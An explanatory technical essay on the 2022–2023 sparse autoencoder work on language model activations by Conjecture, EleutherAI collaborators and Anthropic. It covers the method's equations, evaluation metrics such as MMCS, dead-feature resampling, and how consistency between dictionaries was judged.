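# The first sparse autoencoders on language model activations in 2023, and how their success was judged

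## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and why is it hard to tell whether it worked?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. In December 2022, it recovered hidden structure from artificial data for which the correct structure was already known. During 2023, a group around the research collective EleutherAI and another at the AI company Anthropic applied it to small language models, and both reported finding large numbers of interpretable parts. Nobody knew the correct structure for these models, so the groups had to rely on indirect evidence that the method had worked.

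### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main pathway through a transformer as a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Each layer has a feed-forward block, the MLP, whose units are called neurons. The MLP activations are the outputs of those neurons after a non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

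Neurons are hard to interpret individually because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monosemantic unit would respond to only one thing. There is even less reason to interpret the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from or write to it, and get a model that behaves identically with different coordinates.

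One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in very small networks. A network trained to fit five features into two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were usually active. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint version of its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. For full-sized language models, superposition was a hypothesis, and to a fair extent it still is.

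If it holds, each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and the sparse autoencoder has to recover that list from the activations alone. Ordinary linear algebra can't do this because, with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same vector. Assuming that only a few weights are non-zero at any time makes the problem tractable.

### The equations and the penalty

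The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, has one hidden layer:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is an activation from the language model. The matrix $M$ has one row $f_i$ for each hidden unit, and there are usually more hidden units than dimensions in $x$. Each row is a direction, and multiplying by $M$ measures how far $x$ points along each one. The bias $b$ sets each unit's threshold, and ReLU replaces anything below it with zero, which leaves a list $c$ of non-negative strengths. The second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $f_i$, each weighted by its strength. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and a hidden unit and its direction make up a learned feature. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix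 to detect features and to rebuild the activation, while Anthropic trained a separate matrix for each.

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths in $c$ multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$ that the researcher picks.

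Without the penalty, an autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly while finding nothing except the coordinate axes. It would only need two hidden units per dimension, one pointing each way along the axis. Now suppose the model uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for a feature, and that this feature is active with strength 1. The axis units need strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 to rebuild it, which gives a penalty of 1.4α. A single unit pointing along (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of 1, which gives a penalty of α. The penalty therefore favours dictionaries in which a few well-placed directions account for each activation. This works only if every row of $M$ has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without making anything sparser.

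Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features, whose average per token is called L0. That count is very hard to minimise directly, so the L1 penalty is used instead, but it also shrinks the features' activations. Suppose a single feature has to reconstruct the number 2 under the loss $(2 - x)^2 + |x|$. The correct answer, $x = 2$, gives a loss of 2, but the minimum is at $x = 1.5$, where the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. In general, with an L1 coefficient of $\alpha$, an isolated feature of strength $a$ settles at $a - \alpha/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\alpha/2$.

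This effect is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured it in language model activations and found that it got worse as the coefficient rose. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained an L1 autoencoder on a toy network, froze the choice of active units and re-fitted only their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5%, an indication of how much the penalty had shrunk them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest units for each token (TopK). The 2023 autoencoders all used L1, so the penalty would have caused some of their reconstruction error even if their directions had been perfect.

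### The synthetic test of December 2022

It was an open question whether this simple recipe finds the right directions until Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested it on data they had made themselves. They published the result in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from Conjecture, the AI safety company where they did the work. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 5 of these on average, with strengths between 0 and 1, and they gave the autoencoder only these sums. To make the data a bit more like a real network's, they made some directions much more frequent than others and correlated their probabilities of being active.

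To score the outcome they used mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. Write $F$ for the $G$ true directions and $D$ for the learned ones. Then

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(F, D) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(F_g, D_j)$$

For each true direction, the MMCS takes the cosine of the angle between it and the closest learned direction, then averages these cosines. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The highest cosine is 1 for the first true direction and 0.8 for the second, so the MMCS is 0.9.

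The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely for L1 coefficients from roughly 0.03 to 0.3. (Conjecture averaged the error over dimensions and the penalty over hidden units, so with 512 hidden units these values correspond to 0.015 to 0.15 in the loss above.) It also worked with dictionaries up to about eight times larger than the true set, though the larger ones needed larger penalties. The researchers had thought it plausible that the autoencoder would instead rebuild the data well from the wrong directions.

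MMCS has weaknesses that matter because it is used later to compare two learned dictionaries. Several true directions can share the same match. In the two-dimensional example, a dictionary containing only the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) would still score 0.71. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of synthetic tests for autoencoders, uses a stricter score that pairs true and learned directions one to one. MMCS is also above zero by chance, and two unrelated sets of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions score about 0.2.

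The measure also depends only on a feature's direction, not on whether its unit switches on. Bal counted how many well-matched learned features (cosine of at least 0.90) never fired when the true feature was present, and found 2 of 22 in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a degraded one.

The 2022 test was a mild one, with only twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a harder problem, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time, and frequencies spread over several orders of magnitude. Of the four newer autoencoder designs they tried, three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. None of the four was the L1 design of 2022 and 2023, so this isn't a direct test of it. A theoretical analysis,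 *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), likewise found that full recovery generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse. I think the 2022 test shows that recovery is possible under favourable conditions, but not whether a language model's activations meet those conditions.

### No answer key

There is no list of a language model's true directions to score an autoencoder against. Conjecture had three substitute checks that pointed to the right settings on synthetic data but gave no clear answer on a small language model. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder together with the data, didn't match how interpretable the features seemed. They settled for a combination of reading the features by hand, counting how many were alive and how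 often they fired, watching the reconstruction loss, and testing on toy models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the current version of Anthropic's 2024 study of the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, still lists the lack of a clear "ground truth" objective among its limitations.

Training already minimises reconstruction loss, but a low loss doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features. Conjecture had seen in 2022 that with too small a penalty, an autoencoder could reconstruct the synthetic data well but recover the directions badly. The same happened in Bal's toy network. The L1 autoencoder with the weakest penalty had a reconstruction loss of 0.003 and recovered 15% of the true features, while the one with the strongest penalty had a loss of 0.014 and recovered 77%.

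Even when the sparsity is fixed in advance, reconstruction error can favor an autoencoder with the wrong features over one with the right ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from 50 true features, with 11 active on average, and allowed the autoencoder only 5. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one they set by hand to the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The trained one did better by blending features that tend to occur together.

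Even perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has learned the right directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that a solution can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar failure in practice, running 200 fits on synthetic data in which some features occur only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect every time, but no fit recovered the full dictionary. The typical best match had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and far more units were active than the data required.

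So a low reconstruction loss could not have shown that the 2023 dictionaries were right, although they may have been.

### Five different claims

"It worked" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

- The learned features are interpretable. Someone can describe in words what sort of text activates a feature, and the description holds up on new text.
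- They are more interpretable than the alternatives, such as neurons, random directions or the output of older statistical methods. This is a relative claim, so it can be true while most features remain obscure, and it depends on how strong the rivals are.
- The model uses them. An autoencoder sees only activations, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that its features could in theory reflect structure in the training text with no relevance to what the network does. Testing this takes an intervention, for example removing a feature and observing what happens to the output.
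- They are complete, meaning that together they account for everything the layer contributes. A dictionary of excellent features can still miss the rare ones.
- They are the model's true features, the directions it actually computes with.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The dictionary of doubled axes described earlier is complete, since it rebuilds every activation exactly, but it leaves the polysemantic neurons as they were. A learned feature could be easy to describe, and removing it could change the output in a sensible way, even if it is the wrong unit because it merges two true features that nearly always occur together.

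The last claim also assumes that there are true features to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and declined to commit to one. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Even if true features exist, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody can measure their recovery without access to them. Researchers can instead measure whether two separate training runs produce the same dictionary. If they don't, at least one has missed the true features, but if they do, both can still be wrong in the same way.

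The 2023 papers did not all make the same claims. Bricken and colleagues said their most important claim was that the method extracts features significantly more monosemantic than neurons, which is the second item on the list. Cunningham and colleagues argued for the second and third items. They also concluded that their work "indicates that it is possible to resolve superposition in language models", which would require something close to the fifth.

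## Which language models were decomposed, by whom and how?

Before the 2023 papers, Yun, Chen and colleagues used a sparse dictionary to decompose a language model's activations without an autoencoder. Their paper, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), studied BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted one dictionary to the 768-dimensional residual stream at all layers together, reasoning that each layer's output is a sum of what the earlier layers added.

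Their loss had the same two terms as a sparse autoencoder's, but they used no encoder. Instead, an iterative algorithm searched for the best strengths for each activation. A second step then adjusted the dictionary to fit those strengths, and the two steps alternated. Rare words got extra weight so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate the dictionary.

To interpret the directions, Yun and colleagues read the text on which each was strongest, and they ran further tests on a few. One direction seemed to stand for "left" in the sense of leaving. A classifier given only this direction's strength at layer 4 could tell the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned for the task. These results are strong for the directions tested, but the examples were hand-picked. Yun and colleagues didn't compare their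 directions with random ones or intervene on the model to check whether the model used them.

### From tiny models to Pythia

Conjecture's December 2022 report, which recovered the synthetic directions, also described a first attempt to decompose a language model. The researchers trained a six-layer model with 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream on Wikipedia text. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of up to 102,400 features on its 1,024-dimensional MLP activations.

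One of Conjecture's substitute checks relied on dead features, hidden units that never activate. If a unit's ReLU outputs zero for every input, the unit receives no gradient, so training can't revive it. On synthetic data, features died almost only when the dictionary was larger than the true set or the penalty was too strong, so the first dead features to appear as the dictionary grew could indicate that it was large enough. No features died on the language model, even in the largest dictionary. This would imply that the model had more than 100,000 features, but Conjecture called the evidence very weak and tentative.

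Sharkey later wrote in a comment on Conjecture's report that he regretted giving the number because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. That seems likely, since they were trained on about 15 million vectors, fewer than 150 for each feature in the largest dictionary. He also thought it had been silly to divide the L1 penalty by the number of features. This makes the penalty a hundred times weaker in a dictionary of 102,400 features than in one of 1,024 with the same coefficient, and few features die when the penalty is weak.

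The follow-up, done in January and February 2023, used a much smaller model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons per layer. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides posted on 30 April, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported that the checks now looked much more like those on synthetic data. They very tentatively put the number of features in one layer at 512 to 1,024, of which about 600 were easy to label. In their random sample of 31 labelled features, one responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. They marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, and some of the others look doubtful too, such as one for "August" and "march" that also responded to "section".

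Sharkey and colleagues blamed undertraining for the earlier mismatch. But they had also changed the synthetic data, which now had eight times as many directions as dimensions instead of twice as many, so it's hard to say what removed the mismatch.

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who were working with EleutherAI, replicated both steps. They posted the synthetic experiment on 2 June, and on 16 June Cunningham posted results from a six-layer language model with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per layer. The model predicted text poorly, so its features may not be typical of better models. Its loss of 5.13 is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 170 equally likely ones, compared with 21 for Conjecture's larger model on different text. The group fixed the penalty by no longer dividing it by the dictionary size, after which one coefficient worked for a wide range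 of sizes. They also found many features that recurred across dictionaries, but most features in a dictionary of 2,048 had no counterpart in a larger one, and many of these unmatched features were never active.

The group then moved to Pythia, a family of public language models from EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. On 5 July, Riggs (2023), in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, reported on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the smallest of the models used in this work. He trained two dictionaries separately and treated close matches between them as real features, on the intuition that the two were unlikely to find the same wrong feature. He checked the 70 best-matched features for about two minutes each, so calling most of the 600 monosemantic was an extrapolation.

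Six hundred is also well below the layer's 2,048 neurons, and Riggs expected 8,000 to 16,000 features to be learnable. Most of the poorly matched features he looked at were dead or nearly dead, with fewer than ten activations. Another of his dictionaries seemed to have learned little except the individual neurons, which the L1 penalty is supposed to prevent.

Three days later, on 8 July, he reported more than 3,000 features in the residual stream of the same model. He had trained dictionaries of one, two, four and eight times its 512 dimensions, and only the largest size could have held that many features in a single dictionary. Most of the features responded to single words or to related ones such as "not" and "'t". Others responded to German text, titles in capitals, or the question-and-answer format used on Stack Exchange. He posted quickly because the results looked so strong, and hadn't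 yet compared them with any other method.

*AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (Cunningham, 17 July 2023) used automated interpretability scores to compare learned features with neurons. Its only MLP dictionary had 2,048 features, the same as the number of neurons in the layer. The comparison could therefore show that learned features were easier to explain than neurons, but not that the layer contained more features than neurons.

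### The September and October papers

Cunningham and colleagues submitted their paper on 15 September 2023 and last revised it on 4 October, the day Bricken and colleagues published theirs. The Cunningham paper later appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. The table compares both papers with Conjecture's first attempt.

| | Conjecture, December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
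|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Own model, 6 layers | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Own model, 1 layer |
| Its training text | Wikipedia part of the Pile, 30 billion tokens | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | The Pile, 100 billion tokens |
| Activations | MLP, 1,024 dimensions | Mainly residual stream, 512 and 1,024 dimensions | MLP, 512 dimensions |
| Dictionary size | Up to 102,400 | Half to 8 times the dimensions | 512 to 131,072 (1 to 256 times the dimensions) |
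| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Tied | Separate |
| Training vectors | About 15 million | 5–50 million, usually 1–3 passes | 8 billion, no repeats |
| Dead features | None seen | Left dead | Resampled during training |

The two 2023 teams were only partly independent. Sharkey supervised and co-wrote the September paper, while Anthropic was already working on similar methods when Conjecture's report came out. Both teams trained their autoencoders with an L1 penalty, on models trained on the Pile. Both succeeded, which suggests the method doesn't depend on one particular model or kind of layer, but a flaw in the training method or something unusual about the Pile could have misled both teams.

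Anthropic had first tried other approaches, including building models without superposition. Conjecture had also found this increasingly attractive because extracting features afterwards looked so expensive. Bricken and colleagues trained models with very sparse activations, to the point where only one neuron fired at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They use a small example to explain why. Suppose each of four equally likely features determines a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce the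 loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

They also tried several classic dictionary learning methods, which usually find the strength of each feature in an activation step by step, as Yun and colleagues had done. They preferred the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of vectors. They also worried that iterative methods might be too powerful and find features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An encoder that does one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract the same features. This is a sensible reason to use the encoder, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features the encoder finds.

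Cunningham and colleagues presented a general tool whose training runs each took under an hour on one graphics processor. They said that their features were more interpretable than those of other methods and could pinpoint the causes of a particular behaviour more precisely. They acknowledged that the dictionaries missed some of the information in the activations. Bricken and colleagues made a detailed case for a few features, such as ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, which they admitted choosing because they were easy to analyse. They also argued that the typical feature in the dictionary is interpretable and that all the features together explain a non-trivial part of the layer.

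### Residual stream or MLP activations

Comparing learned features with the neuron basis is a stronger test in an MLP layer than in the residual stream. There is little reason to expect individual dimensions of the residual stream to mean anything, so a learned feature can be clearer than they are without being very clear. In an MLP layer, each neuron has its own non-linearity and some neurons are fairly monosemantic, so it is harder for learned features to be clearer than the neurons.

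Bricken and colleagues also simplified the problem by using a model with one layer. They expected it to have fewer true features, so that dictionaries that took little compute to train might cover them all. They could also train the model on far more text than its size called for, which they hoped would make its representations cleaner. Because only the output comes after the MLP, a feature's effect on the predicted tokens is close to linear and easy to calculate.

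However, the model is very unlike the ones people use. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons, and its single layer has only about 200,000 weights, compared with about 19 million across all the layers of Pythia-70M. Bricken and colleagues conceded that the near-linear path to the output makes features more likely to be linear directions, and so makes the results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They were reassured by the EleutherAI group's success with deeper models, but that success was mostly in the residual stream, and the method worked worst in the middle MLP layers of the Pythia models.

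### Tied or separate weights

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights for three reasons. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same or nearly the same as the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory needed and avoids having to choose which of the two directions to interpret. They saw no loss of performance from tying on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations.

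Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder weights separate, and found that they differed after training. To see why this could help, suppose that two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and that only the first is active, with strength 1. With tied weights, the second unit measures the activation along its own feature's direction and gets 0.8, although that feature is absent. A high threshold would remove this false reading, but also any weak true ones. A separate encoder can instead measure the second feature along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first feature, so the reading is zero.

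The trained autoencoders did something similar. Three features for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) had similar dictionary directions, but their encoder directions pointed further apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, that the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5. Tying the weights would have forced it to 1, so I think the evidence favours separate weights, at least for MLP activations.

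The autoencoders also differed slightly in their biases. The September autoencoders had a bias only in the encoder, while Anthropic's also subtracted a learned vector from each activation before encoding and added it back after decoding. Without such a vector, the features have to account for any constant offset in the activations. Bricken and colleagues found that the autoencoder failed on toy problems with an offset unless they included the vector.

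### Training data and dead features

The papers differ most in the amount of data. Bricken and colleagues used 160 to 1,600 times as many vectors as the EleutherAI group, and said that more data made features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret. Their features typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. A feature that fires on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times in their 8 billion vectors, but only 5 to 50 times in the EleutherAI group's training sets, so the EleutherAI dictionaries probably had little chance of learning it.

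Dead features were the other main obstacle. On MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues still found many features that were more interpretable than neurons, but many others died. In a dictionary twice the size of the layer, less than half the features might be active enough to score, which for Pythia-70M would mean fewer than 2,048 out of 4,096. The early layers were an exception, with a large fraction of features active. Separate encoder and decoder weights kept more features alive, but the group concluded that, in the middle layers, its training method could not reliably learn dictionaries with more live features than neurons.

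Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A set of live features can't show this if it has fewer features than the layer has dimensions, however interpretable those features are.

Some of the unscored features may have activated rarely rather than never. The scoring procedure skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. At 64 tokens each, the fragments total 3.2 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would appear in about three fragments. Many of the features that Anthropic found interpretable would have fallen below this threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues say that many of their features never activated in the corpus, so rarity can't explain all of the unscored features.

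Anthropic's remedy was to resample dead features during training. The procedure ran at four points, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of the million training steps:

- Find every feature that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
- Run the autoencoder on 819,200 activations and record how badly it does on each.
- For each dead feature, draw one of these activations at random, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
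- Point the feature's dictionary direction at that activation. Give its encoder the same direction but only a fifth of the average length of a living feature's, and set its bias to zero.
- Reset the optimiser's memory for the changed weights.

The new feature starts in a part of the data that the dictionary handles badly, and its short encoder vector makes it fire weakly at first, so it doesn't disturb the others. Bricken and colleagues found that this method gave more interpretable features and a lower loss than leaving dead features alone or restarting them at random, though it still caused sudden jumps in the loss. They said they had no rigorous ablations for their training changes, only intuition and anecdotal evidence.

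Anthropic's researchers also named repeated passes over the same data as one cause of dead features. The September autoencoders were often trained with more than one pass, and Cunningham and colleagues used ten for their main interpretability comparison. This may have contributed to their trouble with MLP layers, but nobody tested the effect separately. The two papers also differ in the model, the data, the weights and the treatment of dead features, so comparing them can't show which choice made Anthropic's large MLP dictionaries possible.

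### Choosing between dictionaries without a good metric

Every team trained many autoencoders and had to decide which to trust. On synthetic data, Conjecture had seen the reconstruction loss stay flat as the sparsity penalty rose, then jump when the penalty became too strong, which indicated a range of good settings. In Pythia, Cunningham and colleagues found that raising the penalty smoothly reduced the number of active features and increased the error, with no bend in the curve to suggest where to stop. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but noted that confirming it would take many more experiments.

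Bricken and colleagues tried comparing autoencoders by total information, with less being better, but dropped the measure. An autoencoder with hundreds of features active per token and a low error could score better than a sparser one with a higher error, even though the goal was sparsity.

The guides the researchers used instead were not very reliable either. When they inspected features by hand, some that made no sense at first became understandable after a closer look. Toy models were crucial early on, but only for testing the method. For the language model itself, they called feature density, the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires, an extremely useful guide.

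A histogram of these densities often had two peaks. In one dictionary, they were near one token in ten million and one in 100,000. Almost all the features in the more frequent group were interpretable and almost none in the rarer group were, so the team could count the frequent ones as a quick measure of quality. The evidence for this was also anecdotal. Larger dictionaries kept revealing more and rarer features, so Bricken and colleagues inferred that they had not found all the features even in their one-layer model.

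They believed that the very rare group was an artefact of training. Nanda's replication gives some reason to doubt this. More than half of his features were very rare, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, so that 95% of them fired together on one input. The same direction appeared when he trained with different random seeds, and he took this as a sign that it was a real property of the language model. He couldn't work out what it represented. When he forced the autoencoder to avoid that direction, the rare features gathered around a new one.

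## Did different dictionaries find the same features?

No one had a list of a language model's true features, so the best available check on a dictionary was to compare it with a second one. When Riggs reported his first Pythia features, he reasoned that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights should make different mistakes. If both find almost the same direction, it probably comes from the language model and not from an accident of training.

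Comparing dictionaries can catch random mistakes, but not mistakes that the training objective rewards. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, blending features that tend to occur together lowered the reconstruction error, so a second run on the same data would probably learn similar blends. Two dictionaries that had both learned the neuron basis would also agree perfectly. Agreement is good evidence that the dictionaries found the true features only if nothing else is likely to have produced it.

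### Three diagnostics from synthetic data

In December 2022, Conjecture's researchers needed a way to choose the dictionary size and L1 coefficient for a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations. They found three measurements that could be used to identify the best settings on synthetic data (about 512 hidden units and a coefficient between 0.03 and 0.3) without using the true feature directions.

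- The first dead features appear just past the right settings. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty that left none were 512 units and 0.177.
- The loss has flat regions. The L1 term has one too, before it falls to zero, and the autoencoder recovered the true directions where it overlapped with the flat region of the reconstruction loss.
- A dictionary resembles larger ones most when it has the right size. The researchers measured this with the MMCS, looking up each direction of the smaller dictionary in the larger one. A dictionary of the right size holds the true directions, and a larger one holds them too, plus some spare units. A dictionary that is too large has spare units of its own, which match nothing in particular, and one that is too small has to merge or drop features.

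On the 31-million-parameter language model, the first diagnostic failed because no features died. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 features, the number of neurons in the layer, but had no peak to mark the best settings. The MMCS with larger dictionaries never rose above about 0.4.

The researchers suggested that the real data might be much noisier than the synthetic data, or that the features had not converged even though the loss had. They also had doubts about the loss diagnostic, which standardised the logarithms of the two losses and added them. Sharkey and colleagues marked the diagnostic as deprecated in their April 2023 slides.

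### The smaller model

The other two diagnostics worked better on the model with 64 neurons per layer. In a sample of 31 labelled features from the resulting dictionary, many were narrow and clear, such as one for the 9 in dates like 19xx and one for the "'t" in negations. But Sharkey and colleagues marked one as polysemantic because it responded both to "Eqs" (equations) and to the beginnings of brain terms such as "medulla". Another responded to the token "rational" and to words about terrorists, and a third to "parking" and "Im".

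Agreement between dictionaries had helped to choose the settings, but perhaps a fifth or more of the resulting features still mixed unrelated things. The labels came without similarity scores, so the sample can't show whether the mixed features were the ones that other dictionaries failed to find. It is also possible that a model with a 16-dimensional residual stream really does treat some unrelated words alike.

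### Two peaks, one of them chance

An MMCS is an average, so a value of 0.4 could mean that every feature has a mediocre match or that a few have excellent matches and the rest have none. One commenter on Conjecture's report therefore asked to see the whole distribution. Cunningham and Riggs's group plotted such a distribution in June 2023, using dictionaries for the 128-dimensional MLP activations of its own small model.

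The distribution of best-match cosine similarities had two peaks. Some features had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, and the others had a best match with a similarity of about 0.25 to 0.4. In a dictionary of 512 features, most were in the upper peak. A dictionary of 2,048 had a greater number of close matches, but most of its features were in the lower peak, so the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) fell as the dictionary grew.

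The lower peak is what chance would produce. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so the best match among $n$ random directions has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

The group compared its 2,048 features with a dictionary of 4,096. With $n = 4096$ and $d = 128$, the formula gives 0.36. A finer calculation gives about 0.32, with most individual matches within a few hundredths of that. Robert Huben, a member of the group, simulated random vectors and got a peak at about 0.3. The features in the lower peak therefore matched the larger dictionary no better than random directions would. Under the same assumptions, a match of 0.9 has a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁰.

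The formula gives only about 0.15 for the best match among 102,400 random directions in the 1,024-dimensional activations of Conjecture's larger model. An average of 0.4 was therefore far above chance, and would result if three features in ten had matches of 0.95 and the rest matched only at chance level. In the smaller model's 64-dimensional activations, 1,024 random directions would give about 0.46, so an average of 0.4 would not be evidence of shared features. An MMCS is hard to interpret without the number of dimensions and the dictionary size.

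One weakness of this baseline is that learned directions aren't evenly spread, so two unrelated features could match better than two random vectors. Judging by a later experiment on Pythia-70M, this is unlikely to matter for close matches. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) took pairs of residual stream dictionaries and randomly rotated one of each pair. This kept the angles within the rotated dictionary but destroyed any correspondence with the other. No feature then had a match above 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, features that matched above 0.7 also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. For the second-best match, the median was 0.03 or less.

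The June group also checked whether the features its dictionaries agreed on were just individual neurons, and found that they weren't. By a standard measure of diversity, the closely matched features were spread over the equivalent of 85 of the 128 neurons, compared with 82 for a random vector.

Many features were in the lower peak. The dead ones among them would match only by chance, because a unit that dies early keeps whatever direction it had. Others might have converged with more training. The number of features with a match above 0.9 grew significantly during training, but the average match rose so slowly that the group couldn't tell whether the dictionaries would ever agree completely.

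### From similarity to a count

In July, Riggs reported that more than 600 features of one Pythia-70M dictionary closely matched a feature in another, the "600+" in his post's title. One of them, which responded to the dollar signs that open formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with its match. In the layer's 2,048 dimensions, the best match expected by chance would be about 0.1.

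Riggs knew that agreement between dictionaries on single neurons would count for little, so he checked whether the LaTeX feature was just one neuron. It involved between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, and perhaps several hundred. In the dictionary that seemed to have learned the neuron basis, most features correlated with a single neuron. A second dictionary with the same fault would have matched that one almost perfectly, so a high number of matching features can be misleading.

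The criterion also left out features that looked real. One poorly matched feature responded to the letters "rom" and affected only the token right after them, such as "berg" or "eters". After training other dictionaries on more data, Riggs added a note that he had found more features like this, which seemed meaningful but were missing from the other dictionary. Six hundred was therefore the number of features shared by two particular runs, not an estimate of how many the layer contained.

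### Agreement between two language models

Each of these comparisons used a single language model. In a stricter test, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each, using activations from different tokens. The fifth neuron of one model doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron of the other, so they couldn't compare the features' directions. Instead, they ran both models on about 41 million tokens and correlated the features' activations.

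The Arabic script feature had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.92 for both the DNA and Hebrew features and 0.85 for the base64 feature. The researchers picked these four features by hand, but the median correlation across the whole dictionary was still 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons with neurons. Part of that gap may exist because each feature had 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron had only 512.

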